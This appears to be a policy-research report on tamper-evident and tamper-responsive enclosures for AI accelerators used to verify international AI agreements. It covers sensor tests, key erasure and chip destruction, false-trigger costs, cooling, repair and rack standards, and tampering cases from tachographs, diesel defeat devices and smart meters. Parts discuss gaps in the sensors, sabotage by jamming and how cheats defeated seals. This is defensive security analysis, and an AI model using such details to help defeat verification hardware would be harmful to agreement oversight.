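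A robot lowered needles through small holes in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm inside. A harder ten-day test used a running Dell server, with its fans on and its processors alternating between idle and full load. Before the test began, the monitor recorded 300 readings under varying load and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. Staat and colleagues then set the threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms. A laboratory instrument detected a 1 mm needle, pushed 40 mm into the case, at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

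The 117 positions were a favourable subset of the 170 points where the needle could enter the server. Most of the others were in an area that the antennas covered poorly. Sensitivity was also low close to the walls, so an attacker coming from below might reach the underside of the main board unnoticed. Staat and colleagues did not test plastic needles carrying a thin wire, or an attacker who had studied the system and adapted to it. The laboratory instrument took 250 milliseconds per reading and the prototype averaged ten readings, so each decision used about 2.5 seconds of data, whereas Petrie and Aarne look for a response within milliseconds.

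Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, list further problems: an attacker might manipulate the signal, environmental noise limits reliability, and regulators restrict the use of such a wide frequency band. To address these, they add a panel with adjustable radio reflections, which lets the monitor alter the radio environment inside the case, and they report that it improved the system's sensitivity and robustness. The method is still attractive for retrofits because a few antennas can cover a large case, and technicians can open the case and record a new reference afterwards.

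### Keys derived from the enclosure itself

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a fingerprint that comes from random variations in manufacturing. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes an enclosure whose fingerprint is the pattern of small differences in capacitance across a mesh in its wall. When the device starts, it measures these differences, converts them into a key and uses the key to decrypt its other secrets. When the device switches off, the key disappears from its memory.

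Such an enclosure needs no battery because the device derives its key from the enclosure's capacitances at each start instead of storing it. If somebody drills through the wall while the power is off, the capacitances change, so the device derives the wrong key at the next start and cannot decrypt its secrets.

Heat and age change the capacitances too, so the device has to correct small errors without also correcting the damage from an attack, which *The Wiretap Channel* calls a dilemma for designers. Suppose the device can correct errors in up to 10% of the bits in the fingerprint. If warm weather alters 4% and a large hole alters 30%, it can easily tell them apart. A very fine hole that altered 5% would go undetected unless heat added enough errors to exceed the limit.

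A PUF may also react too slowly to protect a running device, because the key is already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that generating the key might take seconds, and an attacker could act between two measurements. They suggest adding sensors that respond within milliseconds. In principle, these sensors could run on mains power while the device is on, and the PUF would protect it while it is off.

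While the device derives the key, the key also passes through wires and registers where an attacker with laboratory equipment might read it. Petrie and Aarne propose arranging these wires and registers so that an attacker would have to damage the PUF before reaching them.

### Erasing keys, silence and destruction

Erasing the keys is the simplest response to tampering. The device can no longer sign receipts or decrypt stored data, but the accelerator still works. That is enough for a verifier who only needs to know which devices to distrust.

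The verifier also needs to learn when the keys have been erased. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that inspectors should investigate any accelerator that misses one. The device has to sign each signal and include a value that changes, such as the time, or the operator could replay an old one. A network fault would look the same as tampering until somebody checked.

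Erasing a key can stop the accelerator only if the accelerator needs that key to run. A designer could use the key to encrypt the firmware or the chip-specific settings. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy of the firmware could use it on every captured device, and a single rogue employee at the manufacturer might leak it.

The enclosure therefore has to disable the chip permanently to enforce rules on future use. Petrie and Aarne describe three methods. Capacitors charged during normal operation could send a destructive surge into the chip, using circuits outside the die. Antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, could alter the chip's circuits so that it stops working, but the designer would have to build them into the die. The third method, which is more experimental, is igniting nanothermite on the chip's surface with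 an electrical pulse.

An accelerator could also be built to stop working without an alarm to trigger it. Petrie (2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks among the chip's computing circuits, each of which enables essential logic only if it has recently received authorisation. He chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location.

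| Mechanism | Can it be added to a finished accelerator? | Does it need power while the server is unplugged? |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and surface patterns | Yes | No |
| Mesh or radio sensors with key erasure | Yes, if the keys are in an added device | Yes |
| Mesh that generates a key | Yes, to protect the added device's secrets | No |
| Capacitor surge | Probably, with circuits outside the die | Yes |
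| Antifuses | No, the die has to include them | Yes |
| Authorisation blocks across the chip | No, the die has to include them | No |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers protecting AI systems against the most capable states, lists tamper protection among the features buyers should require in accelerator contracts. It advises them to approach chip makers early, because such features have to be in the design before tapeout, when it goes to the factory. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says some approaches could work on installed chips if engineers had temporary access to them. It rates tamper-proof chips as moderately feasible within one to five years.

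### The cost of a false trigger

A device that destroys its accelerator when attacked will sometimes do so when nobody is attacking it. The expected yearly loss is:

number of enclosures × false triggers per enclosure per year × value destroyed each time

In a hypothetical cluster, 100,000 accelerators cost $40,000 each, or $4 billion in total. Each tray of four has its own enclosure, and a false trigger destroys all four accelerators. The operator replaces every tray it loses and uses the cluster for five years.

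| False triggers per tray | Trays lost a year | Yearly loss | Five-year loss as a share of the original hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 years | 2.5 | $0.4 million | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 years | 25 | $4 million | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 years | 250 | $40 million | 5% |
| 1 in 10 years | 2,500 | $400 million | 50% |

At one false trigger per tray per century, losses would reach the 5% that Petrie and Aarne thought acceptable if regulations required it. The enclosures and interrupted training runs would add to the cost.

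Engineers would have to run 3,000 trays for a year without a false trigger to show with 95% confidence that the false-trigger rate is below one per tray in 1,000 years. The radio experiment covered one server for ten days. Staat and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the readings, which guaranteed that there would be no false alarms. Even if they had fixed it beforehand, ten days without a false alarm would be consistent with a rate of up to about 110 a year.

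If any one sensor can trigger the response, the enclosure is harder to defeat, but the sensors' false trigger rates add up. Ten sensors that each trigger falsely once in 1,000 years would together cause a false trigger about once a century. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most of these, but an attacker could then set off one sensor without triggering the response.

A fault in the building's cooling or power supply could also affect every tray at once. An event that destroyed the whole cluster, with a yearly probability of one in 1,000, would add $4 million to the expected annual loss. A rival could try to cause such an event deliberately, for example by jamming the radio in Staat and colleagues' design, which sets off the tamper response. They argue that jamming therefore gains an attacker nothing, which is true for a thief who wants the keys but not for a saboteur who wants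 the accelerators destroyed.

Erasing only the keys, instead of destroying the chips, would avoid most of this cost. If an inspector's visit to check the tray and issue new keys cost $2,000, 250 false alarms a year would cost $500,000 instead of $40 million. An error rate that makes self-destruction unaffordable could therefore be acceptable for verification.

### FIPS 140-3 and the cards certified at Level 4

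FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that store and use keys. It has four security levels. At Level 2, a module must show evidence of tampering. At Level 3, it must also detect the opening of covers and doors and erase its secrets. Level 4 requires a protective envelope around the entire module that detects penetration from any direction and triggers immediate erasure. A Level 4 module must also protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures, and against faults caused by an attacker.

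Staat and colleagues describe two products with different physical protections. The module in Amazon's key management service has Level 3 physical security, with a hard metal case and a switch under its removable cover. IBM's 4767, a plug-in card certified at Level 4, has a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature.

Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at Level 4 in April 2025, sold by IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. The public records for IBM's cards refer to FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. *Certificate #4558* (2023), from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the validation programme, covers the 4770 card at Level 4 and was due to expire on 21 September 2026. According to NIST's *Certificate #3164*, the 4767 is already on the historical list because its active period has ended. The sec-certs database entry *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor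 Security Module* also gives Level 4 under FIPS 140-2. These records do not establish that any of the cards has Level 4 under FIPS 140-3, which a buyer would now need to confirm.

A certificate also covers only particular versions of a product. NIST's entry for the 4770 lists the exact part numbers and firmware, and under the 4769's entry, loading components outside the tested set ends the card's validated status unless those components are validated separately. A guarantee processor whose rules change every few months would need a way around this, perhaps by certifying the hardware and the update mechanism and treating the rules as data. Both NIST entries mark "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable, so the rating does not cover attacks beyond the standard's specific requirements.

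IBM's cards have a good record against physical attacks. Tech Monitor reported that an early model, the 4758, was the first product to reach Level 4 under the original FIPS 140-1, and an analysis cited by Staat and colleagues found that it resisted physical attacks well. Researchers later extracted a key from a 4758 by exploiting a weakness in its software, without breaking through the enclosure. The cards are a limited precedent for AI accelerators because they are small, give off far less heat and only have to erase their secrets, not destroy themselves, which FIPS does not require.

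### Whether an enclosure can withstand a state

In 2021, Staat and colleagues wrote that they knew of no successful real-world attack on a leading security module, and in 2025 Petrie and Aarne reported that nobody had publicly broken the current IBM and Private Machines devices. This is weak evidence that states can't break them, because a state has no reason to announce a success. Manufacturers also keep their designs secret, so few independent researchers can test the devices.

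Petrie and Aarne concede that states can "likely compromise the best current secure enclosures". They consider hardware security more favourable to attackers than cryptography, and suggest that a state might plant a weakness, such as vulnerability to a particular laser attack. They also mention rumours that private US government projects have developed more advanced protection, which outsiders cannot assess.

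TamperSec, which is developing enclosures for AI hardware, makes a much stronger claim. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that the company's product "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips". The post is advertising, and an independent attempt to break the product would be much better evidence.

The cost of breaking each additional device after the first, which Petrie and Aarne say is hard to estimate, may matter more than the two positions. The 16,384 GPUs in Meta's run would fill 4,096 four-GPU trays. Suppose a state has 100 teams that each open one tray a day, and half the attempts destroy the accelerators. The state would need 8,192 trays and 82 days to assemble the cluster. If practice let each team open eight trays a day with a 95% success rate, it would need about 4,300 trays and less than six days. Treaty partners might have time to respond in the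 first case but hardly any in the second.

For verification, even the faster method leaves thousands of damaged enclosures for inspectors to find, unless the state can also repair the evidence.

Petrie and Aarne's plan starts with a tamper-evident enclosure. They estimate that adapting existing methods to data-centre accelerators would take two to ten person-years and could produce a deployable design within one to three years, with outside specialists trying to defeat it. They would pursue a tamper-responsive enclosure that could withstand an overt state adversary as a separate project, and only if a promising design emerged. They suggest that governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge whether such an enclosure is feasible.

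## Cooling, repair and server compatibility of sealed enclosures

IBM's sealed security cards give off little heat, but an AI server gives off kilowatts, and its parts fail often enough that operators expect to open it. An enclosure for AI hardware has to let the heat out and allow repairs without giving an attacker a way in.

### Chip, tray, rack or room

Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures around anything from one chip to an entire data centre. An enclosure around a single chip can be added early in the supply chain. To alter the logic inside, an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam machine, a laboratory tool that cuts and rewires circuits. But the operator can access everything that leaves the chip, so the chip should encrypt it. An enclosure this small also has to fit one particular accelerator closely. A larger one depends less on the chip's details, so engineers could probably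 deploy it sooner.

| Boundary | GPUs in each enclosure | Enclosures for 100,000 GPUs | What the wall protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | 100,000 | The dies and HBM |
| Board (GB200) | 2 | 50,000 | Also the host CPU |
| Compute tray | 4 | 25,000 | Also the NICs and drives |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 1,389 | Also the NVLink cables and switches |
| Room | Thousands | A few | Everything, including anyone who enters |

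An attacker who breaches a larger enclosure gets more GPUs. To collect as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a state would have to breach 4,096 enclosures if each held one tray, but only 228 if each held a rack. A larger enclosure also has more surface where a flaw could go unnoticed and more parts that can fail.

The best place for the enclosure depends heavily on where the NVLink connections between GPUs run. In a typical H100 server, the links among the eight GPUs stay inside the case, so an enclosure around the case protects them. In an NVL72, they leave each tray over copper cables, where an operator could tap the traffic unless the GPUs encrypt it. Enclosing the whole rack protects those cables, but it also seals in 72 GPUs, any of which may need repair.

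A guarded room requires no changes to the servers, and technicians can repair them normally. But anyone inside the room can reach the hardware, so security depends on controlling who enters and what they do. In an international agreement, the operator usually owns the building, so the verifier would need its own way to watch it.

### Getting the heat out

According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The enclosure wall can go between the chip and its cold plate, or outside both.

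A wall under the cold plate has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The temperature difference across it is:

power × thickness ÷ (thermal conductivity × area)

If 1,200 watts flow out of a chip through 20 square centimetres, half a millimetre of copper in the heat path would raise the chip's temperature by less than 1 °C, but a tenth of a millimetre of ordinary plastic would raise it by about 300 °C. A tamper-detecting mesh needs an electrical insulator between its tracks, and plastic film would block too much heat to be used there. Ceramics such as aluminium nitride also insulate electrically, and half a millimetre would add only about 2 °C. Engineers would still have to build a mesh into the ceramic and keep it pressed evenly against the chip.

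If the enclosure wall is outside the cold plate, liquid can carry the heat out through the wall. The four GPUs in a tray give off up to 4.8 kilowatts, and about 7 litres of water a minute can remove that heat if the water warms by 10 °C. This takes only two hoses, but an attacker might push a probe through them. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing a protective layer in the opening that blocks probes but lets liquid through.

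Another proposed design is a closed loop, in which the coolant never leaves the enclosure. A heat exchanger at the wall transfers its heat to a second liquid outside, so no hose crosses the wall, although the exchanger itself needs protection. The extra heat transfer makes the chips warmer unless the outside liquid is colder. If the loop has its own pump, replacing the pump requires opening the enclosure.

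Air cooling is harder to combine with a sealed enclosure. Eight H100s at 700 watts each need about 310 litres of air a second if the air warms by 15 °C, so the server needs large openings at the front and back. Petrie and Aarne suggest that metallised foam could fill these openings, leaving no straight path for a tool, and that radio sensing could detect changes in the foam's shape, but they give no test results. The foam would obstruct the airflow, so the fans would have to work harder, and dust in the pores might change the radio signal.

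A tamper-evident case is more practical than a fully closed one for air-cooled H100 servers, because it could keep its ordinary vents behind a fine grille that inspectors check for damage. Liquid-cooled racks are better suited to a fully closed case, since hoses or a heat exchanger can carry the heat out. But the NVL72 still uses fans to cool its NICs and drives, so a closed rack would also need an internal cooler for that air.

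### Failures during Meta's Llama 3 run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on Llama 3, reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, in 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones, or 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The GPUs accumulated about 2,420 GPU-years, so the rate was about 0.135 hardware interruptions per GPU per year. However, Meta's table of causes lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, when 148 is 35% of 419. If the count of 148 is right, the rate is closer to 0.15.

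In a newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, 78% of them from hardware. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 0.08 hardware interruptions per GPU per year. They also estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, which implies about 0.23 hardware interruptions per GPU per year if the hardware share is the same.

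| Source of the rate | Hardware interruptions per GPU a year | Tray of 4 | Server of 8 | Rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000-GPU job | 0.08 | One every 3 years | One every 18 months | 6 a year |
| Llama 3 | 0.135 | One every 22 months | One every 11 months | 10 a year |
| 100,000-GPU estimate | 0.23 | One every 13 months | One every 7 months | 16 a year |

These rates overstate how often somebody would have to open an enclosure, because many faults clear without a physical repair. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures among 504 B200 GPUs over 55 days. Nvidia's error codes identified ten of them, and the recommended remedy for each was to restart the software, reset the GPU or reboot the server. The other seven included unreachable machines and slow performance. However, a fault may return after a reset, and a GPU that keeps failing eventually needs replacement.

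Some faults also occur outside the enclosure. Network switches and cables caused 35 of the interruptions in Meta's run. GPUs can repair some memory faults themselves. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), a study of a supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs, describes how a GPU substitutes a spare row of memory for one that fails. The supercomputer's operators replace GPUs that repeatedly fail to do this.

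Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, but more than three servers may have needed repair, because automated systems can take a faulty server out of a job and leave the repair for later. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures required repair by the vendor. If those rates are per server, each server fails about once every two to four years.

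### Spare capacity and supervised repair

None of these studies reports how often a technician had to open a server. If hardware interruptions occurred at the Llama 3 rate and one in ten required opening the server, a sealed tray would have about a 76% chance of staying shut for five years. A sealed rack would need opening about once a year and would have less than a 1% chance of staying shut that long.

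Spare GPUs inside the enclosure can postpone repairs. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which contain extra memory to replace regions that wear out. Under the same assumptions, if an NVL72 operator planned to use only 64 of the 72 GPUs, the spares would have about a 94% chance of lasting five years. But the eight spares are 11% of the rack's GPUs, more than twice the 5% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne would accept under regulation. The calculation also leaves out failures that could disable many GPUs at once, such as a broken switch or a coolant leak.

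The effect of a chip failure also depends on the network's layout. The GPUs in an NVL72 all connect through central switches, so the others can keep working if one fails. Google connects its TPUs in a grid where chips pass data through their neighbours, so a failed chip disrupts the routes around it.

Operators already keep whole spare servers outside a job. Lablup's cluster had three for every 60 in use, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports four for every 60. The K2 cluster had hardware problems almost every week, and each time its operators moved the failed server out and restarted from the latest saved copy of the model. Cui and colleagues project that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cover GPU failures, and about a quarter as much if availability rose from 99.5% to 99.9%.

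The same practice works with sealed trays. A technician could replace a failed tray with a sealed spare and take the failed one, still closed, to a room where inspectors watch the repair. The inspectors would then reseal it, issue new keys and record any replaced parts. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, one repair for every ten hardware interruptions would mean about 1,350 supervised openings a year, or nearly four a day. If every interruption required a repair, there would be 37 openings a day.

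Faults tend to recur in a few machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half the times operators withheld a server from a job, though some of these exclusions were precautionary. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. Inspectors could schedule such machines for thorough repair. They should also watch for operators who invent faults to get particular trays opened.

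Tamper-responsive enclosures make repairs harder. Each repair would require a new mesh. The device also needs an authorised way to switch off its tamper response before a technician opens it, and an attacker who stole that authorisation could open the device without triggering the response. If the response destroys the accelerator, the verifier might prefer to discard a failed tray rather than create such an authorisation.

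### Rack standards, power, fire and warranties

An enclosure that fits existing racks is quicker to deploy. Petrie and Aarne recommend standard tray or rack dimensions, such as those of MGX, the open rack design that the NVL72 uses. A sealed tray has to connect to the rack's power, coolant and NVLink, and its walls must fit into the same slot. Liquid-cooled trays have little room for walls because designers made them shorter than air-cooled ones to pack the GPUs closer together. A wall around the rack leaves the trays unchanged but takes up floor space and may block the doors and aisles that technicians use.

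Power also has to pass through the enclosure wall. A rack that draws 120 kilowatts at about 50 volts needs roughly 2,400 amps, which requires thick conductors. An attacker could use these conductors to disturb the voltage or measure what the chips are doing. Placing the power converters inside the enclosure would allow thinner high-voltage cables, but the converters would then add heat and be harder to repair.

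Fires inside a sealed enclosure may be harder to detect and put out, because smoke may take longer to reach detectors outside and the room's extinguishing gas or water may not get in. Each enclosure might therefore need its own detector and a way to cut its power. Tamper-responsive designs add fire hazards of their own, since they contain batteries and some would contain charged capacitors or nanothermite. Heat from a nearby fire might also set off their temperature sensors, so a small fire could destroy accelerators it never reached. The agreement would have to let firefighters open enclosures in an emergency and set rules for inspecting them afterwards.

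Petrie and Aarne's 25 design goals include cooling, rack compatibility and reliability, but not warranties. A manufacturer might refuse to repair hardware that another company has enclosed, especially if the hardware overheated and the enclosure could have been the cause. Even if the manufacturer honoured the warranty, its engineers would need supervised access, and faulty parts sent back to the factory would leave the verifier's control. The operator and manufacturer would need to settle these terms before anyone sealed a cluster.

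### Shielded racks and guarded rooms in the SL5 draft

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, suggests what operators might accept to protect their own models. It requires servers that process the most sensitive models to be in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. The shielding might also help a tamper detector based on radio reflections, since it would block outside jamming and keep the detector's own signals inside. But it works only if the openings for power, coolant and data don't let radio waves through.

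The racks stand in "Red Zones", rooms built to US government rules for intelligence facilities. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and ducts for air, power and fire suppression must not weaken it. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and everyone else, including vendors' technicians, needs a continuous escort. Guards must respond to alarms within 5 minutes if sensitive material is stored in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers.

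Some of these rules suit supervised repair, because escorts and logs already cover each technician's visit. Others conflict with verification. The draft bans wireless devices and forbids staff from bringing cameras into a Red Zone, but proposals for tamper-evident enclosures rely on round-the-clock video. The draft also cuts the network off from the outside, so a sealed tray could not send a remote verifier regular signals that it was intact. Inspectors might have to collect signed records in person instead.

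The draft warns that operators cannot add these capabilities at short notice, because construction and hardware purchases take years. Its goal is to make the highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. It leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels, whether to isolate the most sensitive systems by rack, room or building, and how to separate cooling, power and fire suppression that several Red Zones share.

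Official standards are also at an early stage. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) includes talks on the SL5 draft, a less demanding SL3 standard from RAND and a government framework for data-centre security. By August, NIST had published its own draft, SP 800-239, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief or site security manager certifies the facility. The draft asks whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A rival state would have even more reason to want its own inspectors.

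## The tampering record of sealed devices on vehicles, meters and gaming machines

Nobody has yet sealed AI servers on a large scale for a verifier, so there are no figures on how often operators would tamper with them. Other industries have decades of experience with devices whose users gain by defeating them, such as the recorders used to enforce limits on truck drivers' hours, pollution controls on diesel engines, and household electricity meters.

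### Tachographs in European trucks

A tachograph records when a truck or bus is moving and who is driving it. EU rules normally limit driving to 9 hours a day and 56 hours a week, and inspectors check this using the tachograph's records. Staff make up 30–40% of a transport firm's operating costs, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011), so a firm that breaks the limits to get more hours out of each driver can undercut its competitors.

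The digital tachograph, compulsory in new vehicles since May 2006, has a recorder in the cab, a motion sensor at the gearbox and a cable between them. Each driver inserts a personal smart card. An approved workshop seals the recorder and the sensor, and the device encrypts the data it stores. The Commission's own assessment lists many ways in which cheats had already defeated the device, which enforcement officers widely considered a "tamper-proof" way to record driving.

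In 2007 and 2008, national authorities found about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks, or 3.3 per 100 checks. Some of these drivers had not tampered with the tachograph but had driven without a card or with somebody else's. European associations of traffic police and inspectors told the Commission informally that card misuse made up about 40% of tachograph fraud, and manipulation of the sensor signal about 30% of tachograph offences. If the 30% applied to all the offences, about one check in 100 found a manipulated signal. The associations also reported that British authorities found fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of their checks.

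None of these figures is a reliable estimate for the whole fleet. Inspectors tend to stop trucks that look suspicious, which raises the measured rate, but they can miss a well-hidden device, which lowers it. The Commission cautiously assumed a rate of 2%. It converted this to 45,000 vehicles, although 2% of the six million vehicles with tachographs would be 120,000.

Later figures come from the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024), which gives each type of offence as a share of the total, and the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024), which gives the totals. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives approximate rates:

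| Period | Vehicles checked at the roadside | All recording-equipment offences per 100 vehicles | Misuse or manipulation alone per 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 9 million | 3.3 | About 1 for manipulated signals, from the informal 30% share |
| 2019–20 | 4.1 million | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 2021–22 | 3.6 million | 4.7 | 2.6 |

One vehicle can account for several offences, so the share of vehicles with a manipulated tachograph is probably lower than the last column suggests. The rate of misuse and manipulation roughly doubled between the last two periods. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had already reported that manipulation was rising compared with other roadside offences.

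A higher recorded offence rate could mean that drivers cheated more or that inspectors looked harder. In 2021–22, inspectors in Finland and Bulgaria found 0.24 offences of all kinds per 100 working days checked at the roadside, while those in Slovenia found 44.67. Drivers' behaviour is unlikely to differ 186-fold between EU countries, so much of the variation must come from how each country checks and reports. Misuse and manipulation made up 39% of roadside offences in Malta, but the Maltese figures cover only 22 vehicles. The Dutch share of 35% is better evidence because it comes from about 27,000 vehicles.

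### Workshops, spot checks and a new tachograph

Seals did little to protect the tachograph. The EU set no minimum standard for them, so their quality varied widely between countries. Some were easy to forge, and anyone could buy fakes online. The Commission had also heard that people sometimes sealed parts that needed no seal, to avoid fines from officers who did not know the rules, and these extra seals made tampering harder to recognise.

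Many cheats falsified the signal from the motion sensor to the recorder and did not tamper with the recorder itself. Companies sold products for this, and television programmes in several countries discussed the simplest kind. Encrypting the records did not prevent it, because the data were already false when they reached the recorder.

Dishonest workshops were another problem. When EU countries approved workshops for the digital tachograph, they chose from those that had serviced the older models and tried to exclude the estimated 30% with a history of fraud. Inspectors still doubted some of the rest, especially workshops owned by the transport companies whose vehicles they calibrated. Audits rarely caught workshop fraud. Dutch inspectors had more success arriving at random just after a calibration and asking the workshop to repeat it.

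Delays also helped cheats. A truck stopped at night in France might have to wait until the next day for a workshop inspection, and unless officers immobilised it, the driver could remove the evidence overnight. Only 15 of the 27 member states explicitly allowed officers to immobilise a vehicle for such offences. Reading the recorder took 15 to 60 minutes, against one to five for the driver's card, so officers often read only the card.

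Roadside checks are also rare. In 2021–22, inspectors checked 3.7 million drivers at the roadside, covering 72 million working days. Including checks at company premises, they covered 111.7 million days, or 4.7% of all days worked, which implies that drivers worked about 2.4 billion days in total. The average driver was therefore checked at the roadside about once every 635 working days, or roughly every three years. In 2009, maximum fines for serious offences ranged from €58 in Malta to €5,000 or more in countries such as Germany. A driver who cheated and paid €5,000 at every check would lose about €1,700 a year, which may be much less than the extra driving earned.

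Checks at company premises found 3.81 offences per 100 working days, compared with 2.11 at the roadside. The Commission concludes that premises checks are more efficient, though the higher rate may also reflect inspectors choosing companies they already suspect.

The EU responded with a 2009 amendment that required the tachograph to compare the sensor's signal with a second, independent source of information about the vehicle's movement. The Commission expected this to make manipulation harder but not impossible. According to the UK government's *Consultation on implementation of EU tachograph rules*, a later regulation required a more tamper-resistant device and set stricter standards for workshops. This "smart" tachograph became compulsory in new vehicles in June 2019. Inspectors can check it remotely for signs of manipulation and choose which vehicles to stop, according to the European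 Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024).

The new devices spread slowly. In 2021–22 only 2% of the vehicles checked had a smart tachograph, and 12% still had an analogue one that records on a paper disc, about 15 years after digital tachographs became compulsory in new vehicles. Enforcement also weakened. Between 2019–20 and 2021–22, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell by 15%, and the number of devices for doing so fell by 36%.

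Tampering also occurs in new vehicles. Trans.info's *Routine roadside check in Germany ends with €30,000 fine* describes an almost new truck in which inspectors found a concealed system that made the tachograph record rest while the driver was driving. The system also disabled some of the truck's safety features.

The tachograph's cryptography also became outdated. The rules prescribed particular security methods without allowing for progress in code-breaking, and by 2010 several of those methods were too weak to meet the standard for certifying new equipment. A guarantee processor that has to last for years would face the same problem unless its designers included a secure way to replace its cryptography.

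### Diesel pickups without emission controls

Many owners of diesel pickup trucks in the United States have removed the filters and catalysts that reduce pollution. They do it to improve fuel economy, power or appearance, according to The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*. US law prohibits removing these controls and selling the parts and software used to do it, which are legally known as defeat devices.

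The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2020) estimated that owners removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 heavy pickups, such as the Ford F-250, between 2009 and 2020. That is about 15% of the trucks originally certified with the controls. Over their lifetimes, the altered trucks will emit more than 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides. DieselNet (2020) described the estimate as apparently the first attempt anywhere to measure how widespread such tampering is.

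The investigators added up evidence from about five years of enforcement cases, including sales records, site inspections and interviews, rather than inspecting a random sample of trucks. EPA cautioned that the result covers only the cases it had investigated and does not estimate how common tampering is. The true figure could be higher because the count omits sellers that escaped investigation, although a few buyers may never have installed what they bought.

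A large commercial trade made this possible. Retailers advertised defeat devices openly online and often escaped punishment, partly because enforcement agencies had few staff. In one case, described in Autobody News' *EPA Targeting Companies for Bypassing Vehicle Emission Controls*, the manufacturer Sinister Diesel pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to making and selling the devices over ten years, and agreed to pay $1 million.

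The EPA had known about defeat devices for several years before it made them a national enforcement priority in June 2019, according to FindLaw. Sales records allowed it to trace thousands of altered trucks through a few suppliers without stopping each owner. This method works only when owners buy their defeat devices, because an operator that develops its own leaves no supplier to investigate.

### Manufacturers that cheated the test

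Volkswagen installed its defeat device at the factory, as part of the engine software. The software recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. Volkswagen spent $14.7 billion to settle claims and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. FindLaw points out that regulators had a single company to pursue, whereas many companies were helping pickup owners to cheat.

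The engine maker Cummins later faced a similar case. EPA and California alleged that more than 630,000 RAM pickups from model years 2013 to 2019 had illegal software that helped them pass the standard tests but made their pollution controls less effective at other times. Cummins agreed to a penalty of $1.675 billion, the largest civil penalty under the Clean Air Act, or about $2,700 per truck. According to EPA, Cummins also had to repair at least 85% of the vehicles within three years or pay more.

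A tamper-evident seal would not have exposed either company, because the software came from the manufacturer and nobody opened the engine to install it. Secure boot and attestation would not have helped, since the manufacturer's signature on the software would have been genuine. An accelerator maker or a state that helped design a guarantee processor could cheat in the same way, which is one reason to publish the design.

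The manufacturers also benefited from predictable tests, because inspectors measured under standard conditions that the software could respond to. A guarantee processor avoids this weakness by rechecking randomly chosen results after the accelerator has committed to them. Kimpson's reference recordings for power monitoring are more vulnerable, because an operator knows when inspectors are recording.

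### Ignition interlocks, meters and slot machines

An alcohol ignition interlock prevents a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. US courts and licensing authorities impose it on people convicted of drink-driving. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 15 studies and found that rearrests for drink-driving fell by a median of 67% while drivers had the device. After it was removed, their rearrest rate returned to about that of similar drivers who had never had one. A driver can avoid the device without tampering by using another car. An operator could likewise leave every declared accelerator untouched and train a model on undeclared ones.

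Electricity customers gain directly from a meter that reads low. The best-known fraud involving smart meters, which report their readings over a network, took place at a utility in Puerto Rico. It is described in a 2010 FBI bulletin that the journalist Brian Krebs made public in 2012. The FBI believed that employees of the utility and former employees of the meter manufacturer were altering meters, charging $300 to $1,000 for a home and about $3,000 for a business. It put the utility's possible losses at up to $400 million a year, an estimate that covers one company and does not include the number of altered meters.

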